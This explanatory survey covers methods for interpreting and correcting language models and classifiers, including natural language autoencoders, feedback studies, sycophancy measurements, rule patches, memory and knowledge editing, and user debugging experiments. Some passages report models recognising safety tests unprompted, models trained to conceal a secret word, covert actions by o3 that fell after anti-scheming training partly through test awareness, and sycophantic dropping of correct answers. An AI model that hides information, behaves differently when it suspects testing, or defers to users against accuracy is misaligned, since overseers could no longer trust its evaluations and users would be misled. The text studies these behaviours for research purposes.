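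Šekrst and Geld prefer the standard set by an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This intervention could have shown that the description of the feature was wrong, which a reconstruction score could not.

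Earlier results support the distinction between identifying and explaining. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder, found that a description could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations were better at sorting them into categories. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately by whether it is true of the activation, but this standard doesn't cover what the model goes on to compute.

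The experiments with "mouse" and "penalised" answer part of the objection, since changing the words changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say the evidence comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also suggest that the edit in the rewards experiment may have acted like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment wouldn't establish that the original activation represented a belief about rewards.

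The objection matters most when nobody can check the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for signs that a model had recognised a safety test without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of the problems in one coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when researchers steered the model away from the concept of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial wording or a familiar format would respond the same way.

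The descriptions can also omit what a model has openly written. In one experiment, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its written reasoning than in the descriptions. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to where the model had written it. So the absence of "Bob" from a description would be weak evidence that the sender didn't matter.

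Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part that identifies an activation separately from the part that explains it, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. The reconstructor makes it fairly easy to start such a test, since one can edit the explanation and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for the explanation. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see what happens. If steering fails, the result is hard to interpret, because steering worked only about half the time even in the rhyme experiment.

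### Later evaluations

Blasi Núñez and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, tested autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. They first combined activations for different words, as in "king − man + woman = queen". At the most informative position, the descriptions included the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. This suggests that the verbaliser responds systematically to the content of an activation, even for combinations it never encountered in training.

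They then described the difference between an original model and altered versions that had each learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers gave the original and altered models the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and passed the result to the verbaliser. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. They also mentioned "book" for nearly all of them, so its appearance was weak evidence that a model was concealing that word.

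Describing differences could help developers check a correction. After relabelling Bob's messages and retraining the email program, a developer could describe what had changed and look for Bob's name in the description. Nobody in this study tried that. The method is also limited because an autoencoder made for the original model may stop working after extensive retraining. One stopped working on a version of its model that had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly of code.

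Broader changes were harder to find. In another test, the altered models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and an AI agent had to work out what each had learned. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 1.80 when it could only question the models, 2.67 with natural language autoencoders, 3.18 with activation oracles, and 3.55 with a method that needed no training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned the advice only in passing. The agent often took the style to be the main change.

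Bazzani and Mossing published another evaluation, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, in November 2026. It isn't independent, because it came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and Mossing co-wrote the original paper. They found that descriptions of the activations of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, could reveal things the model didn't report well when asked. The model was better at identifying a writer's age group, native language or historical period from the descriptions than from the text itself.

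They also adapted the test with planted hints. The model answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The hint had caused the error if the model chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. Another model then had to tell these cases apart by reading a description of the activation at the last square.

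The question in Anthropic's earlier hint test was only whether the square marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. In the newer version, the question is what the model would have done without the hint. Accuracy on this question rose early in training and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under other conditions. They cite *Would this change your answer?*, in which natural language autoencoders and several related techniques predicted the effects of edits no better than reading the transcript did.

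The email user wants to know what effect a different sender would have, so she would probably learn more by changing the sender and resubmitting the message.

False claims were easier to reduce through training. Bazzani and Mossing did so by rewarding accurate claims during a short final phase. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training made the descriptions vague instead, since a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. Longer training also made descriptions less informative about a text's historical period and about the model's methods for solving mathematics problems, even while reconstruction continued to improve.

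### Concepts that have no human word

A model may rely on a pattern that English has no good word for. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a way to name such a pattern and then ask the model what the name means. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. In neologism learning, researchers add a new word and train only its embedding until using the word in a prompt produces responses like those in a set of examples.

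In one early experiment, the researchers trained a new word, "~concept", using the request "Give me a ~concept answer" and examples of very short, one-sentence answers. When they asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the new word, its answers included "lack". They had hoped for something like "concise" and took this for a failure.

They then tested the definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." This was closer to the style of the examples than its answer when they explicitly asked for a single sentence. The word "lack" also produced an unusually short recipe from another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro. Hewitt calls such words "machine-only synonyms".

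A model can also give longer definitions. After learning a new word from examples of incorrect answers, Gemma described such answers as showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. Hewitt cautions that researchers don't yet know when models can turn examples into descriptions like this.

Plugging the definition back in is a stronger test than reconstruction in one respect, because it checks how the words affect the model's behaviour. But a description can pass this test and still mislead the user. "Lack" passed, even though few people would have guessed what it meant to the model.

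### Which parts of the computation a model can report

Even an honest account could cover only what the model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that a limited set of a model's internal representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, and that most other processing is automatic and unavailable for either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between a plan that a person can describe and the brain activity that adjusts her posture without her noticing.

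To find these representations, the researchers built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", as Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains. Software first measures how a small change to the activation at one layer affects the final layer, for the same token and later ones, and averages the results over many texts. This produces a table of effects. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

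score of a word = (output weights for the word) · (table of effects × activation)

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the table halves the first number and doubles the second, giving (1, 2). If the output weights are (1, 0) for "hockey" and (0, 1) for "Bob", then "hockey" scores 1 and "Bob" scores 2. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens would rank "Bob" higher, even if the program never wrote his name.

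The J-lens ranks single tokens, so it can miss longer phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to infer "black hole" to answer "event horizon", where the lens shows only "black". The paper's extension uses such clues to propose whole phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. For that puzzle, the method found a representation of the contradiction, although the answer didn't mention it. Replacing one concept's representation with another's shifted the model's answers in the expected direction.

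Gong and colleagues tested their method on 2,400 prompts that each required the model to infer an unstated phrase. The correct phrase ranked in the top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of lens. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, the share rose to between 80% and 99%. The method is much better at checking for a concept that someone already suspects than at finding one nobody has proposed.

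## What changes when a language model is told what it got wrong?

A language model can act on a sentence such as "ignore the sender" without any new labels. A correction given in a conversation lasts until the conversation ends, while one saved as a standing instruction or a stored memory works for as long as the model keeps reading it. Only training puts a correction into the model's weights, which usually requires turning the sentence into examples first.

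*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through language, draws a similar distinction. Telling a model that step 3 of a solution contains an error redirects one attempt without changing the model, whereas training the model on that judgement affects every later conversation.

### Correct feedback that models don't fully use

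Suppose the email program is a language model, and when it misfiles a message, its user explains that the sender doesn't matter. As with Chat-CBM, her explanation is only added to the text the model reads before answering again. The model may fail to use a valid correction, or it may accept a mistaken one.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured how much models gain from nearly ideal feedback. When a model failed a problem, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer and any worked solution, and had it explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The original model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models.

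Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models stayed below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback, by 15% to 25% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and by 3% to 8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. On the four tests they analysed, this model attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to Claude's resistance to clear and accurate feedback, and human checkers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The 100% figure is for AIME and covers only a few failures, because the contest has just 30 problems.

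Explanations helped models much more than being told only that an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems with explanations and 47% when told only that its answer was incorrect. But models often repeated a multiple-choice answer that they had already been told was wrong. Sampling 25 answers at a time and discarding those already tried improved accuracy, though not enough to reach the target. Jiang and colleagues found no link between resistance to feedback and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. The questions that models kept getting wrong also differed from model to model.

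The transcript itself may be part of the problem, since the model rereads its mistake every time it tries again. *Feedback That Backfires*, a 2026 study of small models that use software tools, reports that after a failed command and its error message entered the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same command again in 19% of cases. Before the failure, they would have written it in 0% of cases. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the transcript, whatever the error message said.

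### Editing the mistake instead of replying to it

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model's reply to a correction can fail: the model spoils something that was right, repeats the mistake, or fixes it and then makes new errors further on. The paper tests removing the mistake from the transcript instead. The user edits the wrong passage in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there. If the email program had written "This is from Bob, so it's about hockey", the user could change that to "This is about a deadline" and let the program finish.

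In the experiments, a simulated user that had the right answer pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix, and a second program made the edit. The researchers also tested a version that sent the edited answer as a new message and kept the whole conversation. The table gives accuracy on GPQA after nine rounds.

| Model | Before feedback | Ordinary replies | Edited answer sent as a reply | Edited in place |
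|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6% | 27% | 52% | 53% |

Most of the gain came from showing the model exactly where to make the change. Deleting the old text added eight points for Qwen and almost nothing for Gemma. These models are small, but Choi and colleagues report the same pattern for two larger ones, with 27 and 70 billion weights.

More recent results suggest that models use feedback well when it states a clear fix. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping the name of one software library for another. They then asked models to improve each answer, with or without a user's comment on the error. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%.

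They also used complaints from real conversations, and the share of problems resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the model that judged whether a problem was resolved. The results don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, whose feedback never included the final answer, because applying a stated fix is easier than working out what follows from a criticism.

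### Giving way to wrong feedback

A model that accepted every correction would do well on all of these tests, but it would also accept the user's mistakes. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it defers to a user at the expense of accuracy. In an early experiment reported in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking only "are you sure?" led models to change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

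That figure alone can't show whether the question did harm, since some of the original answers were wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore separates regressive sycophancy, in which a model drops a right answer, from progressive sycophancy, in which it corrects a wrong one. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* scores models on whether they accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

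*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both kinds of change with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC, which consists of school science questions. After each answer, the user objected without giving a reason: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
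|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

When the Qwen models had room to reason, they corrected far more wrong answers than they did without it, and gave up about as many right answers or slightly more. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make it seem that objections only harm a model's answers.

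Whether objecting helps depends on how many of the challenged answers were right to begin with. If that share is a, the model drops right answers at rate k and repairs wrong ones at rate c, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

so objecting helps when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, the threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. Its accuracy was 66%, so objecting to every answer helped. OLMo-2-7B lost accuracy on ARC because it had 77% of the answers right and its threshold was 74%, though the loss is within the margin of error.

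The email user would object to only some of the program's folder choices. Suppose she objects to 100 of them and is mistaken about half. At Qwen3-4B's rates, the program would correctly refile about 22 of the 50 misfiled messages and misfile about 7 of the 50 that were in the right folder. Lee tested only small models and an objection without reasons, so the rates could be quite different for a current commercial model or an objection that gives reasons.

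An apology from a model does not reliably show that a correction has worked. OLMo-2-7B opened about 80% of its replies on MMLU by conceding an error, yet it dropped only 20% of its right answers. Lee also tried to suppress sycophancy by steering Qwen3-4B when it had to answer without reasoning. Steering made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It no longer dropped any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it repaired fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

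### Why models can be both stubborn and suggestible

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that the same model can be overconfident in its first answer and underconfident when criticised. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it another model's answer and accuracy. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could control its advice. They also controlled whether Gemma could see its own first answer.

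When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence, although this gave it no new information.

Yet Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the answer is right at

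(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

which is a fall of 17 percentage points and no reason to switch. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. A fall of that size here would take it to about 37%, and it would change a probably correct answer. It gave roughly the right weight to advice that agreed with it.

Much of this behaviour in conversation seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers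 as often as loosely held ones. The program may therefore agree with a user who asks "isn't this one work?" whether or not she is right, and she may learn little from its agreement.

### Rules that apply only where they should

A correction made in one conversation has to be repeated in the next. A developer can instead give the program a written rule that it checks for every input. Murty and colleagues built classifiers that accept such rules, which they call natural language patches. Each patch has the form "if this condition holds, then this follows".

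A patch can override the answer, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". It can also supply information, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The system handles a patch in two parts. A gate reads the input and the condition and estimates the probability g that the condition holds. An interpreter reads the input together with the consequence and predicts a label. The final prediction mixes the interpreter's with the original classifier's:

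new prediction = g × (interpreter's prediction) + (1 − g) × (original prediction)

For the email program, the user might write "If the message is about a deadline, then label is work". Suppose the original classifier gives Bob's deadline message an 82% chance of being "sports", and the gate's probability g that the condition holds is 95%. An override patch sets the interpreter's chance of "sports" to zero, so the new chance is 0.05 × 82%, or about 4%. For a message about a hockey match, g should be close to zero, so the patch should change almost nothing. If there are several patches, the system applies only the one with the highest g.

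Before anyone can use patches, the gate and interpreter must be trained to apply them. Murty and colleagues trained both on artificial sentences and patches made from a few templates. A classifier could fit many of these sentences without using the patch, since it already treats "greasy" as negative. So the researchers replaced the important adjectives with invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next and was given only in the patch. They also made sure that the patch alone wasn't enough to predict the label. Without the invented words, accuracy on tests that depended on the patch's information fell from 71% to 56%.

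They compared this design with simply putting the patch at the start of the classifier's input:

| Test on restaurant and shop reviews | Original classifier | Patch added to the input | Gate and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the patch when food and service differ in quality | 52.1% | 55.7% | 79.6% |
| Reviews containing slang such as "bomb" | 89.1% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| The same words used literally | 100% | 70.1% | 100% |

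The last row shows that without a gate, the classifier let the patch affect sentences where it didn't apply, such as one about police finding a bomb.

Fine-tuning needed between 16 and more than 100 labelled examples to match these rules. The test with star ratings used only one or two of the rules.

The gate was much less reliable at judging whether two people were married. Seven rules together raised the F1 score from 0.655 to 0.729, but six of them lowered it when used alone. The gate often judged that a condition held when it didn't, and the full set helped mainly because the gate usually gave a better rule a higher score. When the rules changed the classifier's answer, the chosen rule's condition actually held only 43% of the time, compared with 72% when the change made the answer correct.

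The format also has no obvious place for "ignore the sender", which has no condition and implies no particular label. The user would have to replace it with rules about topics, and Murty and colleagues expected their system to perform badly on kinds of rules that its templates didn't cover. The system also can't combine two rules, such as one saying that caviar is food and another about food that tastes overpowering.

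### Classifiers that read a policy

Larger language models can follow free-form instructions, so they don't need a separate gate. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify text according to a policy the developer writes. The model receives the policy and the text together, reasons about how the policy applies, and then classifies the text. To change how the model classifies text, the developer rewrites the policy.

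An email policy could say that topic decides the folder, the sender doesn't matter, and payroll messages are an exception. It would apply to the next message without labels or retraining, and the user could undo it by deleting a line.

Gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's main test, which counted an answer only if the model classified a text correctly under several policies at once. But OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, especially for complex risks. These classifiers are also much faster and cheaper to run, because they don't write out their reasoning for every input. A platform that checks millions of posts may therefore use a small trained classifier to pick out the doubtful posts and a model that reads the policy to examine them.

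This largely removes the need to correct a classifier with examples when a user has a new rule and no labels. But the model learned to follow written rules from a great many examples, and a developer still needs some labelled messages to test whether a new policy works. Training on labels can still be the better choice where they are plentiful and accuracy is critical.

Telling the model to "ignore the sender" also doesn't guarantee that it will, because Bob's name is still in the message. The user can check by resubmitting the message with another name, or avoid the problem by removing the name before the model reads it.

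### Storing corrections in a memory

A policy works best when it is short enough to read every time. A user who makes hundreds of small corrections needs a system that stores them and finds the relevant ones. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built such a system, TeachMe, around a model that answers science questions. As Ai2's *Towards teachable reasoning systems* explains, the model, called Entailer, has to justify each answer with a chain of statements:

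1. For each possible answer, it generates sets of statements that might imply it.
2. It asks itself whether each statement is true and whether the statements really imply the answer, and discards the sets that fail.
3. It looks for further statements that support those in the chain, until its confidence stops rising or the chain reaches a set depth.
4. It gives the answer with the highest-scoring chain.

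In one example, TeachMe concluded that a magnet can pick up a penny, based on the premise that metals are magnetic. The user could see this premise in the chain of reasoning and reply that not all metals are magnetic, and that copper isn't. TeachMe stored the reply without changing the model's weights. When a similar question came up, it retrieved the stored fact and added it to the model's input along with the question.

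This suits the email program well if the fault is a false belief. If the program displayed "Bob's messages are about hockey", the user could answer that Bob also writes about work, and the program could retrieve her answer whenever Bob wrote again.

Ai2 reports that people judged that more than 70% of Entailer's reasoning chains clearly showed how the answer followed. With simulated feedback on a quarter of the training questions, TeachMe came within 1% of the performance it reached with feedback on all of them. After real users had taught it, its performance on hidden test questions rose by more than 15%. This last result matters most because it shows that stored facts carried over to questions nobody had corrected.

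A correction's effect on later answers depends on retrieval. If the search misses the fact about copper, the model answers as if it had never been corrected. If the search retrieves a fact that doesn't apply, the model may change a right answer to a wrong one. Tayal and colleagues list other risks in their survey: poor entries cause mistakes in later answers, old entries go out of date, and attackers can plant false ones. However, someone can find and delete a bad entry because it is stored as a sentence, unlike a change to the weights.

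### Why training on a statement differs from following it

A language model learns from text by raising the probability of each word given the words before it. Training it on the user's sentence, "When filing email, ignore the sender", therefore makes it more likely to produce that sentence. The sentence contains no message and no choice of folder, so the loss doesn't directly measure whether the model chooses the right folder for Bob's deadline.

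Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* how narrow this kind of learning can be. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then complete sentences about Hawthorne but couldn't identify the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Models could answer in both directions when the fact was in the prompt rather than learned through fine-tuning.

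Knowledge editing tries to change a stored fact more directly. A well-known method, ROME, treats a layer as a table that maps the representation of a subject to facts about it. It changes the weights so that, for example, "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edit uses the same kind of calculation as the one that made an image classifier process snow as if it were road.

An edit often works for the fact itself and its rewordings but not for other facts that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If a model learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The leading editing methods didn't make such changes consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights,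 gave the best results.

Jiang and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that models can take a few edits, but that further edits damage their answers to unrelated questions. Editing the email program is also difficult because "ignore the sender" is not a fact about any one subject, so there is no single entry to change.

### Turning a comment into training data

Most methods that use verbal feedback to update a model's weights first convert it into something else, most commonly a score or a preference between two answers. The score or preference leaves out the reason for the feedback, just as moving a message to another folder doesn't record why it belongs there.

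Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model on responses paired with written comments, without converting the comments to scores. The model learns which kinds of response receive which kinds of comment. To get a good response, they give the model a favourable comment along with the request, and it produces a response to match. In a second stage, the model generates more responses this way, receives new comments and trains on those too.

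The model in that method still needs a comment in its prompt when it runs. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a way to remove this need. The model answers once, a judge gives the answer a score and a comment, and the model answers again with the comment in view. Training then makes the better answer more likely when the model sees only the original request.

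In the email program, the model would first label Bob's deadline message "sports". Given the instruction "ignore the sender", it would label the message "work". Training would then make "work" more likely when the model read the message without the instruction. The user's sentence has become a labelled example, with the label written by the model. Correcting the weights still takes examples, but one sentence can produce an example from each message it is applied to.

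If the model misunderstands the sentence, it will produce many wrong examples just as easily. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RLVF*. If a user asks for no emojis in emails to her boss, a model trained on that request may wrongly remove them from messages to her friends too. In their method, a language model writes some prompts where the request applies and others where it doesn't. Training then favours revised answers to the first set while keeping answers to the second set close to the original model's. They report that this reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, while the model followed the feedback about as well as if the feedback had been in the prompt. For "ignore the sender", the second set should include messages from payroll.

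A comment may also apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 48% of the comments in their sample of real conversations should affect answers to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, which belong in a user's own instructions or memory.

The models that developers use to judge answers can be another obstacle. In real cases where a revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem and one without feedback had not, the judge chose the successful revision only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. A developer who trained a model on such choices could end up teaching it to undo its users' corrections.

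### Training on reasons as well as answers

Developers can also train a model on the reasoning that leads from a rule to an answer. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the text of a safety policy together with a request. The model wrote out how the policy applied and then answered. A second model selected the best reasoning and answers, and the researchers trained a model on these with the policy removed from the prompt. The trained model recalled the relevant rules and reasoned from them without being given the policy.

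OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research later used the same approach to discourage covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests, many of them unlike the training examples. Part of the drop may have occurred because the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, which the researchers found made covert actions less likely.

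## Do people find the fault, and does conversation help them?

People often fail to notice that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, even when an explanation shows it, unless they already know what to look for. Once they suspect a fault, they have trouble deciding what to change. Conversation can help people interpret explanations correctly, but it can also encourage them to accept a model's wrong answers.

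Studies of these problems measure whether people feel better informed, get better at predicting what the model will do, or improve the model. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. The email user might find the program's explanations satisfying and still not foresee that Bob's message about lunch will go to "sports". Even if she did foresee it, she might change the wrong thing.

### Finding a fault without a warning

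In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognising animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. One model worked properly, and the others had planted faults, such as a reliance on the background of the photograph.

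With three types of heat map, the working model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and the model that relied on the background got 2, 2 and 3. With each type, most testers noticed that the second model's heat maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

The heat maps did contain the information needed to find the fault. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network could then sort animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, and its heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

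Testers were much firmer about a model that had learned from wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They mostly judged it by its predictions, which they could see were wrong. Checking predictions works badly for detecting a spurious feature, because a classifier that relies on one usually gives the right answer. The email user sees nothing odd when Bob's hockey messages arrive in "sports". Adebayo and colleagues caution that testers may have relied on the predictions because they already knew something about dogs, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar task.

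Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later measured what difference a warning makes, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. To create models whose fault they could verify, they added a feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, to the training images of one class. They then added the same feature to images that the trained model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the class trained with that feature. They treated a model as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

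Two hundred people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious features. Participants saw heat maps, scores from concept activation vectors, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

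| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, which was not enough for people to reject it. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the spurious model. This fits how concept scores work, since they measure only the concepts that somebody has thought to include.

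Heat maps can also raise false alarms. The researchers compared heat maps of hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the hospital tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Heat maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the type of heat map. Those from models that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer might try to remove a fault that isn't there. The researchers also had trouble detecting a reliance on blurred backgrounds with either heat maps or concept scores, even when they tested for it directly.

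*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a score for how well any type of explanation reveals an unknown spurious feature, and suggests that some types may be effective. But a person might not notice a difference between two sets of explanations that software can measure. Software also struggles to find a fault without a lead. Anthropic's AI investigator usually failed to do so, even with natural language autoencoders.

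### Knowing that something is wrong but not what to change

A user who sees a misfiled message knows that something is wrong, but she still has to decide what to correct. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, watched 22 students do this with an email program. The students had no background in computer science and worked in pairs so that they would talk through their reasoning. Each pair had 40 minutes to file messages from the energy company Enron into five folders in a way that would also improve the program's later choices.

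The students could ask the program questions such as why a message wouldn't go to the "Bankruptcy" folder. It answered with a chart of adjustable bars, one for each word, much like those in the later EluciDebug. The program didn't learn from messages the students filed by hand, which encouraged them to use the bars.

On average, a pair ran into 29 difficulties and filed about 16 messages. The most common, at 40%, was choosing which word or message to adjust. The program used about 6,000 words, including those in senders' and recipients' addresses. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn and rejected each because it could fit several folders.

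In another 28% of the difficulties, students couldn't tell why a message had or hadn't moved after a change. Only 12% were about which way to drag a bar or how far. The students could operate the controls but didn't know where to apply them. Practice didn't help, since difficulties were as common at the end of the session as at the beginning.

When students said what information they wanted, 42% of their requests were for specific advice on the repair: which words to change, by how much, and what would happen as a result. Questions about the program's current reasoning came second. Explaining a mistake therefore gives users only part of what they want. EluciDebug later made it easier to choose which words to change by starting with ten words instead of thousands.

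Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the program could point out the words most likely to change its behaviour. This would shorten the search, but it wouldn't show which reason is wrong. For Bob's deadline message, the program might point out "deadline" as readily as "from Bob".

In the group's earlier experiments, even simple corrections had the potential to improve predictions, but some users' corrections made the predictions worse. The 2011 study looked for obstacles and didn't measure how much the students improved the classifier.

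### How giving feedback affects trust

The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a program more when they can correct it. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey, summarises research by Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) on frustration. Explanations of a poor model made users more frustrated because they revealed its flaws, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated. Users were most frustrated when they received an explanation but had no way to respond to it.

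In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, however, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had people correct a simulated program that detected objects in images. They reported that giving feedback lowered people's trust in the program and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not its accuracy improved.

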